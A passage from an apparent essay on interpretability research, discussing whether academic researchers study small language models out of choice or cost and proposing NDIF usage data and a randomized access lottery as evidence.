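The labs' own choices are evidence that these reasons matter. Anthropic developed its first dictionary of features on a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and OpenAI used small models for its sparse circuits, although both companies had larger ones. But both could move to a larger model when they thought a method was ready, as Anthropic did within months. A university group might have had to stay with the small model.

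NDIF's usage records could help show whether researchers study small models by choice or because they can't afford to run large ones. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the old and fairly small GPT-J beside Llama 3.1 405B, so users can choose between them without paying for the hardware. If most experiments still used GPT-J, cost probably wasn't what had kept researchers from using larger models. The records would overstate demand for large models, though, because researchers who are happy with a small one can run it themselves and have less reason to use NDIF.

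A lottery would give better evidence. If a service that offers time on a large model had more applicants than it could accept, it could choose among them at random and compare what the winners and losers published over the next two years. If the winners moved to larger models and the losers didn't, that would suggest lack of access had been limiting them. The comparison should also record whether the winners' projects became more ambitious or more pragmatic, because a researcher might use a better model to trace a longer circuit or to test a probe on more interesting behaviour.
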